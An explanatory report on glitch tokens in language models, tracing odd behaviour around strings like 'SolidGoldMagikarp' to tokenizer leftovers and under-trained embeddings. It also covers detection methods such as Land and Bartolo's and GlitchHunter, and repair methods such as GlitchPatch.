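# How odd observations about language models became explained phenomena

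## What counts as a quirk, and what counts as explaining one

A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its behaviour comes from that training rather than from rules written by a programmer, so developers discover much of what a model does by trying it. Some of what they find is strange. In early 2023, two researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it answered "distribute". GPT-3 reads text in pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which a separate program had chosen beforehand. The explanation was that this vocabulary included "SolidGoldMagikarp" even though the string hardly ever occurred in the text GPT-3 trained on. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) later built on that explanation with a method for finding such strings. The method examines the vocabulary, uses the model's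 stored numbers to pick out suspects, and then prompts the model with them to confirm.

In this report, a quirk is a language model behaviour that observers did not expect and could not at first explain. The definition depends on what observers expect, so an error that nobody finds odd, such as getting an obscure date wrong, is not a quirk.

### From text to numbers

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Every model that Land and Bartolo examined uses a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. For example, if the sample contains "the" five times, "then" three times, "hen" twice and "ten" once, h and e merge first because they appear together ten times, more than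 any other pair.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 10 | t·he, t·he·n, he·n, t·e·n |
| 2 | t + he | 8 | the, the·n, he·n, t·e·n |
| 3 | the + n | 3 | the, then, he·n, t·e·n |
| 4 | he + n | 2 | the, then, hen, t·e·n |

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so "teethe" becomes t, e, e, the. Real vocabularies are much larger. OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257 entries and Google's Gemma has 256,000. But even the small example has an oddity, because the token "he" stays in the vocabulary although no word in the sample produces it any longer. Land and Bartolo found such leftovers in many models. They are a common source of under-trained tokens, which are entries that were rare or absent in the model's own training text.

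The model represents each input token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. To score each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the text, it takes the dot product of that token's output embedding and the model's current representation of the text, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Some models use a single table of embeddings for input and output. Where the tables are separate, the input embedding of a token that never occurs in the training text stays near its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training pulls all weights that way. The output embeddings of all tokens change at every step, because every token is a candidate every time.

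### Attention and the layers

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has layers between its embeddings and its output. Each layer uses attention to move information between positions, then transforms each position separately with a small network.

Attention is a weighted average. From the current representation at each position the model computes three further lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position j and scales the result, which gives a score sⱼ. It then converts the scores into weights:

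weight on position j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sᵢ))

The result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to one, so some positions must receive weight even when none holds anything useful. A layer usually computes many such averages in parallel, each in a unit called a head.

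The sum in the formula stops at i because of the causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, and without the mask it could see the token it is supposed to predict. The mask makes positions unequal, because in a text of 1,000 tokens every position can draw on the first token but only the last position can draw on the last token.

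The residual connection carries each layer's input past the layer unchanged, and the model adds the layer's output to it. Traces of the original embedding can therefore survive through the whole stack.

Apart from the mask, a weighted average ignores token order, because swapping two earlier tokens only reorders the terms in the sum. Models therefore use position encoding to add information about order. Some add a list of numbers for each position to the embedding there. Many newer ones rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, which makes the score depend on how far apart two tokens are.

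### Training and prompting

Pretraining runs the model over a vast body of text and adjusts its weights, the stored numbers that include the embeddings, to give the actual next token a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues adjusting the weights on a smaller dataset, such as examples of good answers to questions. A prompt affects only the activations, the temporary numbers the model computes for that text, and leaves the weights unchanged.

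A model can get a fact from its prompt, where attention can draw on the individual tokens, or from training, which leaves only many small changes to the weights. An experimenter who reports that a model cannot use some fact has to say whether the fact was in the prompt or learned in training.

### The five tests

An explanation of a quirk can be attractive but wrong. Five tests measure how far the work of explaining a quirk has come.

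1. Others can reproduce the effect. A second group, with prompts of its own, should get the same behaviour at a similar rate. A few screenshots from a chat service whose operator has since changed the model will not do.
2. Researchers have mapped its conditions. They can say which models, wordings and input lengths bring the effect on, weaken it or abolish it. A quirk known from one model and one prompt fails here, however often people repeat that prompt.
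3. Changing the proposed cause changes the effect. The clearest pass is a pair of models that differ only in the suspected cause, of which only one misbehaves. It is not enough that cause and effect go together across models that also differ in size, data and design.
4. The explanation predicts new cases. Researchers name inputs or models that ought to show the effect before anyone has tried them, and then find it there. An account fails if it fits every known case but would have fitted the opposite results just as well.
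5. A formal account derives the effect. A theorem passes if the effect follows from stated assumptions about the model and its training. An analogy does not, and neither does a curve drawn through the very measurements it should account for.

A quirk has matured when it passes at least the first four. This minimum excludes the formal account for a reason from the philosophy of science.

### Intervention

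The demand that researchers change the cause goes back to the view that explaining a result means showing how it would have differed under different conditions. Woodward (1997) sets out this view in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, using the example of the electric field around a long charged wire. The textbook derivation gives the strength of the field, and it can also be used to work out the strength for a greater charge, a greater distance or a wire bent into a circle. It also shows that the strength is the same whether the wire is copper or iron. A barometer reading helps predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because moving the needle would neither start nor stop the storm.

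Woodward defines an intervention as a way of changing the suspected cause that meets three conditions. The intervention must be the only source of the change, it must influence the effect only through the suspected cause, if at all, and it must not be correlated with other causes of the effect. The second condition is easy to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a useless drug that patients recover more often after taking, because the treatment has a placebo effect.

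Experiments on language models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model fails to repeat a certain token because the token was rare in training, and so trains the model further on a thousand requests to repeat it. If the failure disappears, rarity still may not have been the cause, because practice at the task may have fixed the failure whatever caused it. Further training on ordinary prose that contains the token would be a better test, though an imperfect one, since the prose may teach the model other things too.

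Language models are easier to study by intervention than most objects of science, because anyone who has the weights can overwrite a single embedding, or block attention to a single position, and leave everything else unchanged. Intervening on the training data is harder because it requires training a model again. Few groups can afford to do that at full size, so much of the evidence about causes comes from small models.

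Explanations also differ in how widely they hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* observes that Hooke's law describes a spring correctly only until someone stretches it too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range of changes, so it can be used to answer more questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Similarly, an explanation of a quirk may hold only for models of one size or one training recipe.

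### Possible and actual mechanisms

A mechanism that could produce an effect may not be the one that does. In *When mechanistic models explain*, a philosophical study of explanation in neuroscience, Craver calls a model how-possibly if it describes a mechanism that could produce the effect, and how-actually if it describes the one that does. His main example is the set of equations Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The equations predict the pulse's shape, height, threshold and speed. But Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had only described how the cell membrane changes its permeability, and that equations of a very different form would probably have worked as well.

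The term m³h in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations shows what worried them. It is easy to read as a physical description, where m is the chance that any one of three particles in the membrane has moved into place and h is the chance that no other particle blocks the way. But they had used two variables because this made the curves easier to fit, and they had no evidence for the particles. Later researchers isolated the actual parts, which are proteins that form channels through the membrane and open and close by changing shape.

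Craver also explains why mapping the conditions that affect a phenomenon is part of explaining it. Two proposed mechanisms can predict the same behavior in the normal case but different behavior in unusual ones, so it helps to know what prevents or alters an effect. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin prevents the action potential by blocking the flow of sodium into the cell, and an adequate account of the action potential has to explain why that block prevents it. Craver also warns against filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can take the place of a missing piece of the mechanism. The warning applies to writing about language models too. Saying that a model "encodes" a fact in only one direction does not, by itself, do more than redescribe its failure to answer in the other.

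Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver holds that an account is deficient if it omits relevant detail. Several critics reply that leaving detail out can improve an explanation or at least do it no harm. The five tests are closer to the critics' view. They require a cause that researchers can change with predictable results, and that cause may be a fact about the training text or a circuit inside the network.

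The distinction matters most for theorems. Suppose someone proves that a single-layer transformer, trained in a specified way, must show a certain quirk. The proof derives the effect from stated assumptions, so it meets the fifth test. Unlike Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, it also refers to real parts, the weights of a network that anyone can build. But a large model is a different system, with dozens of layers and training on natural text, and it may arrive at the same behaviour by another route. Scale models carry the same risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a small simulation can resemble a natural phenomenon and still leave out causes that become important at full size. The theorem therefore gives a how-possibly account of the large model's behaviour. To get further, researchers would have to find in the large model the quantity that the proof depends on, change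 it and show that the effect changes with it.

Maturity is therefore a matter of degree. Two quirks would both pass the third test even if researchers had altered the cause of one in twenty models and the cause of the other in only one small model. Craver likewise places accounts of mechanisms on a continuum, from sketches with gaps to descriptions that are complete in every relevant respect, and he thinks few if any are that complete.

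Explaining a quirk is also different from fixing it. A developer can suppress a quirk by filtering its trigger out of the input without knowing why it occurs, and a quirk can persist after it has been explained. More than a year after the trouble with "SolidGoldMagikarp" became public, Land and Bartolo tested 2,540 suspect tokens in Meta's Llama 3 70B model. For 462 of them, the probability the model gave to the token coming next stayed below 1 per cent, even on prompts that make a normal token very likely. Developers set a model's vocabulary before training begins, and an entry stays in it even if it rarely or never appears in the training text.

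## Tracing glitch tokens to the tokenizer

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across "SolidGoldMagikarp" in January 2023 while trying to generate prompts automatically at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes a method that starts from a desired output and adjusts a prompt's embeddings step by step to make that output more probable. Most points in the space of possible embeddings don't correspond to any token, so the search has to stay near the points that do. To see how tokens are spread through that space, Rumbelow and Watkins clustered the token embeddings of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, an openly available model with the same vocabulary.

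Rumbelow and Watkins used k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies nearest to the average, or centroid, of its own cluster. Many of the clusters held words with related meanings. But when they looked up the token closest to each centroid, the same few strings kept appearing, among them "TheNitromeFan", "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Even when one of these strings was the closest token to a centroid, it rarely belonged to that centroid's cluster.

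That last oddity has a geometric explanation. Suppose the tokens in a cluster all lie at distance 1 from the average of the whole vocabulary, and the cluster's centroid lies at distance 0.5 from that average. The tokens are then typically √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, from their own centroid. A token at the overall average is only 0.5 from the centroid, closer than a typical member of the cluster. Such a token can be the nearest one to dozens of centroids, though k-means assigns it to only one cluster. Readers of the posts recognised this as hubness, a known effect in high-dimensional data in which a few points are near neighbours of a great many others.

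### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

Web searches turned up little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them and got baffling answers. They then used davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that they could run at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable next token. They asked it to repeat each string, wording the request in twelve ways. The replies included claims not to have heard, unrelated words, other words spelled out letter by letter, and insults. In one case the output alternated between "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana". Such variation should not occur at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model chose.

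To find more cases, Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 tokens through the same kind of request. This left a few thousand, which they gave to ChatGPT to repeat in lists of 50, narrowing the set to 374 candidates. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they judged 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". They admitted that their definition of weirdness was fuzzy, so 133 is a rough count. Most of the confused group are word endings. ChatGPT repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics", as would be expected if those endings were almost always attached to the rest of the word in its training data. People later settled on the name glitch token for a vocabulary entry that makes a model behave abnormally when it appears in the input.

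In a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens* (2023), posted three days before Rumbelow and Watkins published, one user reported that ChatGPT and a related model reliably turned "SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", while another OpenAI model reliably turned it into "disperse". The user had used such answers to work out which models shared an ancestor. If a model and its descendants give the same wrong word, the error probably comes from pretraining, and later fine-tuning did not change it.

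GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so a failure to carry out a request would have meant little. Rumbelow and Watkins instead gave them a pattern to continue. Each prompt contained three strings, each followed by a copy of itself, and then a fourth string without a copy. They tested 85 glitch tokens and, for comparison, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

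| Model | Glitch tokens repeated (of 85) | Words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) | Average distance of all tokens from the centroid | Distance of one glitch token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 | 82 | 89 | 3.39 | 1.54 (TheNitrome) |
| GPT2-xl | 43 | 98 | 94 | 1.84 | 3.32 (TheNitrome) |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.06 (SolidGoldMagikarp) |

The nonsense strings are the most useful comparison. They were presumably absent from the training data too, yet the models copied nearly all of them. This is because the tokenizer breaks a random string into short tokens that are individually familiar. The failure therefore depends on the whole string being a single token, not just on the string being unfamiliar.

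A discussion under *SolidGoldMagikarp II* supports this. A reader had noticed that ChatGPT failed to repeat "rawdownload" inside quotation marks but could repeat it without them. According to a reply, the tokenizer turns the string into one token when it directly follows a quotation mark, but into two ordinary tokens, "raw" and "download", when it follows a space. Another reader suspected the quotation marks themselves, because they cut the string off from its context. That explanation fits less well with "davidjl", whose token includes the space before it, so the space helps cause the failure.

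### The centroid hypothesis

Rumbelow and Watkins first supposed, wrongly, that the odd tokens were the ones with the smallest embeddings, those closest to zero. They then proposed that the tokens lay close to the centroid of the entire vocabulary, which was true in GPT2-small and GPT-J, but the reverse was true in GPT2-xl. In that model, the tokens nearest the centroid are common ones such as "It", "That" and "There", and "rawdownload" is the farthest of all. "TheNitrome" is less than half as far from the centroid as the average token in GPT2-small, and nearly twice as far in GPT2-xl.

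GPT2-xl was also much better at repeating the tokens, so Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid might hinder repetition. All three models fit that idea, but three is a small sample, and the models also differ in size and training. Even in GPT2-small, some glitch tokens were far from the centroid. The twenty farthest tokens in the published distances include "inventoryQuantity", "isSpecialOrderable" and "natureconservancy", all of which Rumbelow and Watkins counted as glitch tokens.

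Another suggestion in the same post held up better. If a token rarely or never appears in training, its embedding may stay close to its random starting value, and differences in those starting values could explain why the tokens' positions vary between models. The lists of distances give this some support. Alongside the odd names, they contain many control characters and fragments of characters, which are near the centroid in GPT2-small and far from it in GPT2-xl. GPT-2's tokenizer starts with all 256 possible byte values, so its vocabulary includes bytes that hardly ever occur in ordinary text. These have nothing in common with "TheNitrome" except that they would rarely appear in training.

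### Where the strings came from

Readers found the best clue to why the vocabulary contained such strings. One of them located a file listing "TheNitromeFan", "SolidGoldMagikarp", "RandomRedditorWithNo", "Smartstocks" and "Adinida". All five are usernames from r/counting, a section of the discussion site Reddit where people count upwards, one number per post. The file belonged to a program that maintained a table of the most active counters. Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the user at the top of the table, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts on r/counting.

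Byte-pair encoding turns a name repeated that many times into a single token. But a reply to Daniel's online question *Why does GPT-2 vocab contain weird words* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages from Reddit links that had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval. Long threads of bare numbers are unlikely to be prominent in such a collection. Readers therefore inferred that OpenAI had built the tokenizer from one body of text and trained the model on another, with much of the junk filtered out. OpenAI did not publish the text used to build the tokenizer, so this remained an inference.

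Watkins and Rumbelow (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced most of the remaining strings. Ten came from files for the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, and others from logs of Minecraft and Rocket League. A family of tokens related to "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" came from the code of an online shop. They traced a group including "Skydragon" and "Leilan" to Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. Most of these sources are repetitive, and many are software-generated text that people rarely read. Watkins and Rumbelow said explicitly that they were explaining why the strings were in the vocabulary, not why they made models misbehave.

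The numbering of the vocabulary also supports this explanation. Byte-pair encoding numbers its merges in the order it makes them. "TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and "TheNitromeFan" is 42,090, which suggests that the shorter string seldom occurred without the longer one. Once the longer token exists, the shorter one is a leftover, like "he" in the earlier example. Several glitch tokens are nested this way. For example, "oreAndOnline" is part of "InstoreAndOnline", which is part of "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". Such shorter tokens could be missing from a model's training input even if nobody had filtered the text, because the tokenizer always keeps merging until it reaches the longer token.

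### Tied and untied embeddings

A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* argued that the clustering results were specific to GPT-2 and should not be generalized to GPT-3. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output (tied embeddings), while the commenter believed that GPT-3 used separate tables (untied embeddings). The difference matters when a token never occurs in training.

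Let h be the model's current representation of the text and u the output embedding of some token, so that the token's score is the dot product of h and u. In the simplest form of training, one step changes u as follows:

change in u = −η (p − y) h

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token, y is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it did not, and η is the size of the step. For a token that never occurs, y is always 0, so every step subtracts a small multiple of h from u. If h = (2, 1), p = 0.1 and η = 1, the step subtracts (0.2, 0.1), and the token's score for the same h falls by 0.5. The steps get smaller as p approaches zero, but they never reverse. The input embedding gets no such updates, because the token never appears in the model's input.

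With untied embeddings, a glitch token's input embedding has no learned meaning, and training has pushed its output embedding towards a very low probability. A model asked to repeat the token therefore cannot identify it in the prompt and is unlikely to output it. With tied embeddings, the same list of numbers is used for both input and output, and training has adjusted it only to make the token improbable as output. When the token appears in a prompt, the model uses those numbers as input, although training has not prepared it to do so.

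So the position of glitch tokens in GPT-2 mostly reflects how that model keeps them out of its output. The comment also described a plot of output embeddings against token frequency in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. Some of the rarest tokens had very small output embeddings and others had large ones, with a separate bias term making up the difference. If a model can suppress a token in more than one way, glitch tokens need not all lie in the same place, which may be why the centroid hypothesis worked in one GPT-2 model and failed in another.

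Nobody outside OpenAI could check the argument on GPT-3, because the company had not released the model's embeddings. GPT-J was a usable substitute because it has untied embeddings and GPT-2's vocabulary. The tokens closest to its centroid, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", are all between 0.061 and 0.064 from it, while the average token is 1.00 away. This is roughly what one would expect if training had left their input embeddings near small starting values or shrunk them towards zero. One reader added that untied embeddings should make rare tokens harder to repeat, and GPT-J repeated only 17 of 85. But GPT2-small, which has tied embeddings, repeated only 18, so the repetition test does not distinguish the two designs.

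### Absent from training, or only rare

Rumbelow and Watkins's tentative explanation was that glitch tokens had been involved very little in training. Many readers believed the tokens had never appeared in training, but some of the models' answers are hard to reconcile with that stronger view. ChatGPT repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182" and, for a time, "Smartstocks" as "406". A model might well give these replies if its training data included the two usernames surrounded by the numbers of r/counting. Another reader asked a GPT-3 model for words associated with various glitch tokens. For "gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, it listed cryptocurrency, blockchain and Bitcoin, but for "SolidGoldMagikarp" it listed only synonyms of "distribute".

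Martin Fell, who searched for glitch tokens in newer models, pointed to the same problem. In comments on the forum LessWrong, he attributed glitch tokens to strings being much more common in the tokenizer's training text than in the model's, which requires them to be rare in the model's text but not absent. He also asked how often a token must have appeared in that text if the model's misspellings of it closely resembled the real spelling. And he found that GPT-2 could identify "petertodd" fairly well. This is the name of another Bitcoin developer, and it produced some of the most elaborate reports about GPT-3.

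The long comment on tied embeddings had already used counts from OpenWebText and noted that neither "TheNitrome" nor "TheNitromeFan" occurs there. In September 2024 a LessWrong user called Lao Mein searched the same collection for the suspected glitch tokens. Lao Mein's *Glitch Token Catalog* gives the number of files, out of 20,610, that contain each token. "cffffcc", part of a colour code from World of Warcraft, appears in none of them, and the related "cffff" appears in 156. Most of the rare or absent tokens that Lao Mein tried glitched. In *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, Lao Mein wrote that some tokens begin to misbehave once their count falls to roughly 15. One example was "practition", which occurs 13 times according to *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, mostly in misspellings of "practitioner" and in the word "practitioning".

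A token's count can also be misleading. One token consists of 64 garbled characters, alternating between the same two accented letters. It occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, but every instance comes from archive.org, where old comments contain long runs of these characters. A model can learn little from them except that the token follows itself. The token ".[" appears in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mainly in Wikipedia references, yet it was also on the list of suspected glitch tokens. Watkins and Rumbelow had called the punctuation tokens borderline cases, so its inclusion may be weak evidence about what causes glitch tokens. On balance, the evidence fits rarity and uninformative contexts better than complete absence, although some tokens probably were absent. All these counts come from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, and GPT-3 learned from a larger and different collection.

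### How far the explanation had come by the end of 2023

The effects of glitch tokens had clearly been reproduced before the best-known demonstration stopped working in ChatGPT, which OpenAI appeared to have patched by 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post. The tokens still caused odd behavior in GPT-3 through OpenAI's developer site, and anyone could download GPT-2 and GPT-J.

The newer models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 provided a further check, since they use a different vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens that contains few of the old strings. Yedidia (2023), in *SmartyHeaderCode*, searched 2,000 of these tokens and found new glitch tokens. Fell (2023), in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*, searched another 28,000. He asked ChatGPT to repeat lists of 200 tokens, used a program to find any missing from its replies, and tested those individually. He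 listed 49 that ChatGPT had difficulty repeating, many of them fragments of computer code. For a few, such as "ForCanBeConverted", ChatGPT substituted a different word almost every time. The new vocabulary still included "davidjl", and in June 2023 Willison reported that GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

Researchers knew that the effect depended on a particular token and not on its letters, occurred in models of several sizes, and varied in degree. They had not measured how rare a token had to be to cause it, and had not agreed on how to distinguish a glitch token from an awkward word ending. They also had no formal account of the effect. The argument about embeddings explains why training suppresses an unseen token as output, but it does not explain why a model would reply "distribute", or give any other particular reply.

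Splitting the token "rawdownload" into familiar pieces removes the failure. This shows that the single token is responsible, but not that it fails for lack of training. Showing that would require varying how often a token appears in the training text while keeping everything else the same. A comment under Watkins's *The "spelling miracle"* proposed testing this by adding terms to a vocabulary, leaving them out of the training text and seeing whether they became glitch tokens. None of the posts from 2023 reports a result.

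If glitch tokens arise whenever a tokenizer's training text differs from a model's, a new vocabulary should bring new glitch tokens, and it did. But Yedidia and Fell could not predict which tokens would fail, and found theirs by trying thousands one by one. When Land and Bartolo introduced their automated search in 2024, they observed that there was still no reliable way to identify such tokens.

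## Testing the glitch-token explanation by detection and repair

If a token hardly appeared in training, the numbers that represent it should look unusual, and a search of the model's weights should find the token before anyone puts it in a prompt. Land and Bartolo based their method on this prediction and tried it on 24 open models.

Land and Bartolo first check the tokenizer by converting each token to its string and tokenizing that string again. If the result isn't the original token, they call that token unreachable, because ordinary text can never produce it. More than 1,400 emoji tokens that Cohere added by hand to its Command R models were unreachable. Land and Bartolo also set aside tokens that hold only some of a character's bytes, since nobody can write them into a prompt as text. Many tokens in both groups are untrained, but the later counts leave them out.

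For one model, StarCoder2, the developers had published the text used to train the tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace odd tokens to their origin. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeated a run of dummy Latin to illustrate long variable names in Java. Several Swiss German words came from a list of solutions to a word game. With GPT-2, readers had only been able to infer that repetitive files put strange strings into the vocabulary, but StarCoder2's files showed that a single document could do so.

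### Two measurements on the weights

The first measurement uses the output embeddings. As the earlier argument about tied embeddings showed, every training step pushes the output embedding of an unseen token away from the model's current representation of the text. All unseen tokens get nearly the same pushes, so they should end up pointing in nearly the same direction. Land and Bartolo take some tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later, and average their output embeddings to get a reference vector r. For a token with output embedding u, the indicator is the cosine distance:

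distance = 1 − (u · r) / (|u| |r|)

The bars stand for length. The distance is 0 if u and r point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. With r = (−2, −1), a token at (−4, −2) has distance 0, which makes it a strong suspect, while a token at (1, 3) has distance 1.71.

The second measurement is simply the length of the input embedding, and it works only where the input and output tables are separate. While a token is absent from the text, only weight decay can still change its input embedding. This common training rule shrinks all weights slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. In its usual form, the rule gives

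length after t steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × starting length

where η is again the step size, or learning rate, and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, each step removes one part in 100,000. An unseen token's embedding keeps about 37 per cent of its length after 100,000 steps and under 1 per cent after 500,000. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which slows the shrinkage. If the rate averages half that value, about 8 per cent remains after 500,000 steps. Tokens that do occur keep getting corrections that counteract the decay.

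The result therefore depends on how developers implement the decay, which gave Land and Bartolo another way to check their reasoning. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used no weight decay, and the embeddings of its untrained tokens were not near zero. Version 1.7 applied decay to the embeddings, which brought those of untrained tokens close to zero. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two open models from the research group EleutherAI, apply decay only to weights that a training step has used. The embeddings of their unseen tokens kept low but non-zero lengths, which could still be used to identify those tokens.

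### Prompting the suspects

Neither measurement has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo test the 2 per cent of tokens ranked most suspicious, using three prompts for each. One prompt shows a device repeating its input over and over. Another shows an assistant explaining a nonsense string by repeating it, then asks what the token means. The third repeats the token several times. Land and Bartolo apply a strict criterion, confirming a token as under-trained only if the probability the model gives it stays below 1 per cent on all three prompts.

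A low output probability doesn't by itself show that a token lacked training. In Jamba, a model from AI21, the token that marks the start of a text has a clearly trained embedding, yet the model gives it a probability of about one in a hundred million. This token only ever occurs as input, so the model has learned never to output it.

Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of a vocabulary. To check whether the ranking missed many others, Land and Bartolo prompted OLMo v1.7 with all 49,575 eligible tokens. They confirmed 191, of which 175 were among the 993 tokens ranked most suspicious. The confirmation rate was nearly 18 per cent among those 993 and about 0.03 per cent among the rest.

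With OLMo, both measurements could also be compared with the number of times each token had appeared in training, which the Allen Institute could supply and which isn't available for closed models. The measurements followed these counts closely across ten orders of magnitude, not only among the rarest tokens. This is much better evidence than the counts from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. But rare tokens also tend to be odd in other ways, since they include long fragments and strange runs of punctuation, and a correlation within one model can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of oddness.

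### One vocabulary, different training texts

Models that share a vocabulary help test the glitch-token explanation, because the same strings can be compared across models. EleutherAI built the GPT-NeoX tokenizer from the Pile, a large public text collection, and trained GPT-NeoX on the same collection. The Allen Institute used that tokenizer for OLMo but trained the model on other text.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed | Tested |
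|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 999 |

OLMo has 175 to 179 confirmed glitch tokens, depending on which measurement is used to select candidates, and either count is well over ten times GPT-NeoX's. GPT-NeoX is nearly three times OLMo's size, but Pythia, which is about as large as OLMo and was trained on the Pile like GPT-NeoX, has only 14. The few tokens that fail in Pythia and GPT-NeoX include "FFIRMED", presumably left over from building the token "AFFIRMED".

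Models that use the GPT-2 vocabulary show a similar result. GPT-J and Phi-2 come from other developers, whose training text probably differed more than GPT-2's from the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer. Both have more confirmed tokens than GPT-2. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in either GPT-2 model. This comparison is weaker, however, because GPT-2 has tied embeddings and the other two do not.

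The comparison between Pythia and OLMo is also confounded by weight decay, which shrinks the embeddings of unseen tokens almost to nothing in OLMo but leaves them unchanged in Pythia. Land and Bartolo think this choice probably affects how severe the problem is, so an equally rare token might fall below the 1 per cent mark in OLMo and stay above it in Pythia. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the text would require retraining Pythia on OLMo's text with nothing else changed. Still, decay seems unlikely to account for all of the twelvefold difference, because OLMo's own counts link the suspicious embeddings to rarity.

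### Predicting failures in closed models

The companies behind closed models don't release the models' embeddings, but some publish the tokenizers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share most of their vocabulary with several open models. Land and Bartolo took tokens that had failed in the open models and asked OpenAI's models to reformat a list of supposed passwords containing those tokens, without changing any characters. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens.

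For Anthropic's Claude 2 they had only a tokenizer, so they looked for likely leftovers, which are long tokens contained in still longer ones. For example, "TrileptonPatTuple" is part of "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Claude 2.1 failed on some of these candidates, but none affected the Claude 3 models, for which Anthropic appeared to have changed the tokenizer. Unlike in Yedidia's and Fell's searches, they used the explanation to choose the tokens before testing them, as the fourth test requires.

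*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also tested a detector much like the one the rival centroid hypothesis would suggest. It grouped each model's embeddings into 50 clusters and treated every token in the cluster nearest the centre as a glitch token. Across eight models, only 30 per cent of the tokens in that cluster were glitch tokens, and the cluster contained only 24 per cent of all glitch tokens. The paper's own tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its nearest neighbours, wherever they lie, and divides the network into clusters. It then tests a sample from each cluster and repeats the process on those where it finds failures. GlitchHunter found 63 per cent of the glitch tokens with very few false alarms, using about a quarter of the tokens needed to search the whole vocabulary. So glitch tokens tend to lie close together, but usually not near the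 centre.

### Repairing the tokens

Repair also tests the explanation, because if a particular vocabulary entry causes the trouble, replacing the entry or rewriting its embedding should remove it. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) first tried the simplest replacement, deleting the merge rule that creates the glitch token so that the tokenizer leaves the string in two pieces. In Llama-3.1-8B this fixed 36.82 per cent of the glitch tokens but made 9.73 per cent of the normal tokens fail. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the deletion fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

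The damage occurs because byte-pair encoding builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer has to form it before it can form "Infrastructure". After Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rule that forms "rastructure", the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed on a word it had handled before.

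GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone. It acts after the text has become a sequence of tokens, and replaces a glitch token only where that token actually stands in the finished sequence. "Infrastructure" therefore stays whole. The replacement can be any series of normal tokens that spells out the same bytes, even one that the tokenizer would never produce. For each glitch token, the method takes up to eight promising candidates and tries each on twelve prompts, with the score

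score = fixed / 12 − 2 × broken / passed before − 0.02 × added tokens / 8

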